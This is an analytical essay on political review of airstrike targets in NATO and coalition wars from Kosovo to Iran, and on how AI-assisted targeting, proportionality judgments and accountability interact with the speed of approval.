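AI does little to overcome this sort of refusal. A host government decides once whether to open a base and for what purpose, so its decision takes no longer for a thousand targets than for ten. For the same reason, the decision gives the host almost no information about what the aircraft will hit. How much a refusal matters depends largely on geography. Bombers could fly around Spain, but Project Freedom may have had no way around Saudi Arabia.

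### A war of choice and the defence of NATO territory

The allies chose to fight in Kosovo and Libya; nobody had attacked them. Governments could take two weeks to decide whether to strike a power station because the delay did not put their own cities at risk. They also had to persuade voters that the war was worth fighting, which made each civilian death politically dangerous. In another war like these, at least some governments would probably insist on reviewing sensitive targets, however quickly software prepared the files.

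A Russian attack on a NATO member would make waiting more dangerous and change the kind of target. Tollast and colleagues describe what British forces might face against a single Russian army formation. One such formation has recently included 170 drone crews. Its headquarters could account for another 40 to 45 targets, and there could be dozens of air defence systems and possibly thousands of targets in all. Most would be military and many would move. Under fire from such a force, governments would have little reason to ask for files on individual targets and might have no working link to receive them.

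In a war with Russia, NATO governments would still have reasons to control some strikes. Attacks deep inside Russia could provoke nuclear escalation, which is why even Hart wants central control over strategic targets. British and French military thinking is moving towards strikes far behind the front, according to Tollast and colleagues, and that means more targets near infrastructure that civilians use. Fighting on allied soil would also create a problem that NATO did not have in 1999 or 2011. A mobile phone mast in an occupied town might guide Russian drones while also serving residents and friendly troops, and the occupied country's government would surely want a say before an ally destroyed it.

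Political approval will hold back AI-assisted targeting only if governments keep their present procedures, and past behaviour suggests that they will change them. In 1999, NATO governments moved within weeks to approving categories of target, even though they had no AI and only a few hundred targets on file. In the first days of the war against Iran, Britain went from refusing the use of its bases to approving a category of target, and it widened the category less than three weeks later. Governments will probably still review each target in a small, sensitive group, but exert most of their control through the decision to fight, the list of permitted categories and access to bases.

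Commanders may also run out of weapons before they run out of approved targets. OSW estimates that the United States and Israel used more than 10,000 bombs, missiles and attack drones in the first week of their campaign against Iran, and that they had already used more of several types of precision missile than are produced in a year. A force that can fire 20 long-range missiles a day needs only 20 approved targets a day for those missiles, even if its software has found 3,000.

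## Whether the slowness is a defect or a safeguard

As software finds more targets, governments will probably stop reviewing many of them individually. How much they would lose depends on what the reviews achieved. General Short thought the reviews mostly kept his aircraft away from the targets that mattered. Defenders of the reviews think elected leaders should take a close interest in whom and what their forces bomb, even if that slows a campaign.

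### People waiting for protection

The most serious objection to slow approval is that it led to the deaths of Kosovo Albanians, the people NATO went to war to protect. The objection holds if Yugoslav forces were killing and expelling Albanians, if they would continue until Milosevic gave in, and if political review delayed strikes that would have made him give in sooner.

In *Winning Ugly*, a Brookings history of the war, Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon write that Serbs killed up to about 10,000 Albanians, mostly civilians, and that Serb forces drove some 800,000 out of Kosovo. NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. If slow approval caused one in twenty of those 10,000 deaths, it led to as many deaths as the bombing caused among civilians. A minister who delays a strike to spare civilians can do more harm than the strike would have done, and no casualty forecast for the strike will include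 the people who die because of the delay.

It is doubtful that faster approval would have protected Kosovo's Albanians. Most of them had lost their homes by the Washington summit in late April, so it could have protected them only if it had made Milosevic give in within the first month. Political review did not shield the troops responsible, either. Clark had permission to attack them from early in the war, yet Nardulli and colleagues report that the number of Yugoslav ground forces in Kosovo more than tripled during the fighting. A few weeks before the war, Clark had told Madeleine Albright that the air strikes and the attacks on civilians would be "a race", which the Serbs could win in the short term. Short agreed that NATO "could not stop the killing in Kosovo from the air".

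Daalder and O'Hanlon blame the strategy that the United States and its allies shared, rather than the alliance's way of making decisions or capitals such as Paris and Berlin. Their verdict covers the early part of the war and doesn't justify later delays. In May hundreds of thousands of people were still homeless inside Kosovo or waiting abroad, and nearly all went home within weeks of the war's end. An earlier end would have helped them even if it came too late to prevent the expulsions.

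### Acceptable targets and effective ones

Short also complained that when nineteen governments have to agree, "you get the lowest common denominator". He reasoned that each government decides target by target whether it can accept a strike, and that the targets all of them accept tend to matter little to anyone, including the enemy. He concluded that about half of the approved targets were of questionable value. In an interview cited by Nardulli and colleagues, he called the less worthwhile ones "stop signs and fire hydrants".

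This is a moral objection as well as a military one, because a strike that achieves nothing cannot justify even a small risk to civilians or aircrew. Suppose that one bomb on a refinery's control room would stop production and probably kill two civilians. Bombs on four storage tanks would probably kill one civilian each and leave the refinery working. A government that reviews each target separately, and rejects any strike expected to kill more than one civilian, would approve the four tanks and reject the control room. The approved strikes would probably kill twice as many people without stopping production.

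But Clark's goal of 2,000 targets also produced poor targets, because it encouraged the staff to pick easy ones. Effectiveness is also not the only test of political review. An article reprinted in the American Branch of the International Law Association's *Written Materials Feb 2026 webinar* (2026) argues that law, strategy and legitimacy make different demands on a state at war, so that a state that obeys the law cannot pursue victory in the most efficient way, and its conduct may still not be legitimate. A commander therefore can't show that review is a defect just by showing that governments kept him from the most effective targets. The refinery example does show a defect, but governments could correct it by reviewing related targets together, without reviewing them faster.

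Short also objected that an enemy learns what NATO will not hit. He said the limited hours for bombing bridges created "sanctuary for the enemy". But any restraint that a force observes consistently gives the enemy some protection. Short imposed one himself when he told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. Yugoslav drivers could exploit that rule too, but without it NATO would probably have bombed more refugees. An enemy can learn a fixed rule more easily than it can guess what a president will decide about one bridge, so replacing individual review with general rules could make this problem worse.

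### Short's alternative

Short wanted leaders to make their main decisions early and then stand back. He said commanders should have gone to Clinton, Blair, Chirac, the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder and the Italian prime minister Massimo D'Alema with six sets of targets: arms production, command and control, power grids, lines of communication, troops in the field, and air defences. Short would then have chosen freely within those sets, except for any targets the leaders put on the no-strike list.

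Short's plan would let commanders strike a target unless a government had objected to it. Under individual review, they must wait for approval, so a government's silence blocks the strike. The plan would end the queue for approval and let planners choose targets for their combined effect.

Short's plan would also require leaders to foresee their objections. Nobody could have exempted the bridge over the Sava to protect the volunteers on it before they gathered there. The plan therefore needs a way to add exceptions during the war, but Short did not describe one. He thought that once leaders gave their guidance, they should "grit their teeth" and let the professionals finish the job.

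His model was the 1991 Gulf War, in which countries that joined the coalition had to accept American terms. A Hoover Institution essay by someone who flew in the Kosovo campaign argues that the Gulf War was under more political control than airmen remember. Two days before the bombing began, the secretary of state and a senior colleague went through the target list with the defense secretary and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 13 February, American aircraft hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad and killed an estimated 204 civilians sheltering there. Powell then began reviewing every sortie proposed against the city. The coalition struck five targets in Baghdad in the last two weeks of the war, down from 25 in the two weeks before.

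The broad permission ended when it led to a disaster, and the same might well have happened to Short's plan. NATO's similar arrangement over Libya was more durable, partly because of the Council's zero-casualty rule and the national red cards.

### Governments that answer for the killing

One argument for review is that a government must answer to its public for the people its forces kill. It can do so honestly only for strikes that it chose or could have prevented, so it should keep some power to choose or prevent strikes, even if this slows them down.

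A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, applies this reasoning to AI. It describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's software and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australian commanders remain answerable to Australian law and the Australian people, even when a partner built the system and chose the target.

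However, ministers can be accountable for actions they did not individually approve. They answer for the police without approving every arrest, because they set the rules and can have complaints investigated. Checking targets beforehand also does not guarantee honesty afterwards. Danish officers checked every preplanned target assigned to their aircraft over Libya, yet Airwars describes an apparent Danish cover-up connected with that campaign. The foreign minister said he would have remembered if anyone had told him. Hans Engell, a former defence minister, said the affair threatened the credibility of the armed forces.

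Review by political leaders can also weaken the sense of responsibility among the military. Short said that because presidents and prime ministers were choosing the targets, "I really did not need to go to my lawyer" to ask whether a target was valid. He added that military lawyers had still reviewed every target at some level. But a commander has less reason to question a target that several leaders have approved, and the leaders may assume that his staff would never have proposed a bad one.

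### When another country flies the refused strike

States interpret the law of war differently, so a target that satisfies the strictest ally has passed a harder test than one that satisfies only the commander's lawyers. Review by several governments should therefore prevent some unlawful strikes, but only if the strictest ally's objection changes what the others do. An ally's red card might not change what they do, since Short could pass the refused target to a less strict ally.

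The title of Jacobsen and Saugmann's article mentions both the "optimizing" of coalition warfare and the "ethical dilemmas" of red card teams. Short's practice shows how the two can be connected. If planners know early which country will accept which target, they can assign each target to a willing air force and waste fewer flights. A strict country then bombs the uncontroversial targets, which frees a more permissive country's aircraft to bomb the targets the strict country refused. The red card team has then made the coalition more efficient without making the people near those targets any safer.

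Refusing still lets a government meet its particular duty not to order a killing it believes to be unlawful, even if somebody else will carry it out, and it protects pilots, who deserve not to be given such an order. The refusal helps civilians only if it changes the strike, for example because no other ally has a suitable aircraft, or because people leave the area before another ally is ready. It can also help if planners alter the attack to keep the refusing country involved, as the American planner did at Hawija when he moved the strike to almost midnight.

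Refusing a target can make civilians safer. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, red card teams ask whether they are allowed to strike a target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the means available. If a team refuses because its aircraft carry only large bombs, an ally with a smaller bomb may strike the target instead and do less harm.

A government that says its red card protects civilians could publish what happened to the targets it refused. If it refused ten targets and its allies bombed eight of them in the same way, its refusals spared at most two.

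### Holding the alliance together

According to Nardulli and colleagues, Clark had three military measures of success: losing few aircraft, hurting the Yugoslav army and police in Kosovo, and limiting harm to civilians. He added a political one, keeping the allies together. The Hoover Institution essay quotes him as saying on television after the war that no set of targets was "more important than maintaining the consensus of NATO". The reasoning is that NATO could not fight without its members' consent, and they would not consent without a say in the bombing. A valuable strike that drove an ally out of the war could therefore leave NATO worse off.

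The danger was real, since Germany's governing coalition included the Greens, many of whom had roots in the peace movement. Nardulli and colleagues think the greatest risk to NATO's policy may have been an accident terrible enough to turn the European public against the war and force the alliance to stop. *Positive Objectives, Maximum Leverage*, a Strategy Bridge article on air power strategy, argues more generally that political restraint limits a commander's options, but that lasting success depends on balancing that restraint against military needs.

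Even in the war that Short admired, diplomacy took aircraft away from the main campaign. When Iraq fired missiles at Tel Aviv, President George H. W. Bush tried to dissuade Israel from retaliating by promising a relentless search for the launchers. Planners had assigned 24 F-15Es to that task, and the number of aircraft eventually tripled. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, worried privately that the search would hinder the rest of the bombing.

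Governments can use cohesion to justify too much delay, though. Kosovo's Albanians had no seat on the Council, so governments could put an ally's comfort ahead of the Albanians' safety without answering to them. The need for cohesion also does not settle how much review the allies needed. The best evidence is that sixteen of the nineteen members did not routinely examine the sensitive targets after the first week, and all sixteen stayed in the war. They had helped to set its limits, and they could object if something alarmed them. This suggests that most allies needed a say in the kinds of target NATO attacked much more than they needed to review each target.

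### Proportionality at machine speed

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), an international lawyer at Utrecht University, is more concerned with how speed affects the commander's judgment. The law forbids excessive civilian harm but does not specify how many lives a given military advantage is worth. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Dorsey writes that the commander's judgment is difficult by design, because so much depends on it.

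She argues that AI decision-support systems push commanders to treat proportionality as arithmetic. Some armed forces already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may need no higher approval. A strike below the cutoff can still be disproportionate, since three deaths might be excessive for the sake of one truck. But software can quickly estimate the deaths for many targets, and commanders may take an estimate below the cutoff as proof that a strike is proportionate.

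Dorsey describes several ways this could happen. People may trust a program's output too readily (automation bias) or stay too close to the first number they see (anchoring). Suppose a program forecasts two deaths and an officer then learns that a family has moved in next door to the target. The officer might raise the forecast to four when a fresh assessment would have given eight. Commanders who seldom make such assessments unaided may lose the skill, and staff with a very long list of targets may skip checks to keep up.

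Dorsey accepts that these systems can also help protect civilians. Her paper draws on research into human judgment and reports from recent wars, but does not compare commanders who use the software with those who do not. The 20-casualty limit on Clark's authority late in the Kosovo war supports part of her argument, because it shows that numbers had begun to replace judgment before AI-assisted targeting.

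But the same history gives little reason to think that delay would solve the problem. A misleading estimate can anchor a president who has two weeks to consider it, just as it can a commander who has two minutes. Dorsey recommends training, attention to how software affects reasoning, and safeguards for human legal judgment, but does not propose a minimum waiting time.

### Four things that "slowness" combines

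People who praise or condemn slow approval may be talking about four different things:

- **Time** is the interval between the proposal of a strike and the decision.
- **Independent judgment** is an assessment by people who have their own information and do not answer to whoever wants the strike.
- **The power to refuse** is the ability to stop a strike, or at least one country's part in it.
- **Public accountability** means that those who approved a strike must explain it afterwards to people who can punish or replace them.

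A process can have one of these without the others. Legal advisers exercise judgment, for example, but do not "approve or disapprove targets", as Montgomery writes in *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*.

A hypothetical strike shows which of the four need delay. Planners want to bomb a warehouse that holds rockets, and they forecast no civilian deaths. Their file does not mention that a family has recently moved into the building behind the warehouse. Two bodies review the strike.

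| | Fast independent panel | Slow ratifying body |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 14 days |
| Independent judgment | A lawyer, an intelligence officer and someone who knows the town check recent pictures themselves | Officials read the commander's summary |
| Power to refuse | Any member can stop the strike | Officials could refuse but never have |
| Public accountability | The panel sends its reasons to parliament after the operation | Officials keep no record of their reasons |
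| Result | The panel notices washing on the roof and refuses | The officials approve a file that is now two weeks older |

The panel protects the family in 20 minutes, which the slow body fails to do in two weeks. A body can refuse a target without a long delay, as long as it refuses before the bomb falls. Accountability also requires little delay, because most of the explaining happens later, but somebody must write down the reasons and keep the evidence. The Cove suggests that units keep a record of each strike that began with an AI recommendation, including the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made.

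Video has made such evidence easier to obtain. In Vietnam, according to the Hoover Institution essay, a debriefing relied on the pilot's memory. By 1999, senior commanders could study the cockpit recording within an hour of the bomb's release. But commanders can watch a recording that the public never sees, so getting evidence quickly does not by itself make a government accountable.

Independent judgment takes time. In the scenario on The Cove, the legal officer has only 30 of the 90 seconds to give advice. The article proposes five questions for such moments, the last being what the officer would want to know with ten more seconds. An officer who has a good answer probably needed the extra time. The article also cites reports that Israeli personnel approved a targeting program's recommendations after about 20 seconds, though the Israeli military disputes the reporting. In that time, a second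 person can do little more than confirm that the form is filled in.

How long a reviewer needs depends on what they have to find out. They might spot a family behind a warehouse within minutes from recent pictures, but learning how much explosive was stored at Hawija could have taken weeks. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to collect information. A Danish military report on the Libyan war, quoted in The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark criticises NATO's Libya mission* (2012), found that NATO lacked "sufficient access to tactical information". If no drone photographed a target, delaying its approval by another week would not have given a red card holder the missing pictures.

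A fast panel could not replace governments on every question, because some targets raise political disputes that no expert can settle. Elected leaders should decide whether to cut off most of a country's electricity, and they may need days to argue about it and look for a less harmful method, as France and the United States did in 1999 before they settled on the graphite bomb. A two-week delay because nobody has read the file has no such benefit, and it makes people near the target safer only if they happen to leave in the meantime.
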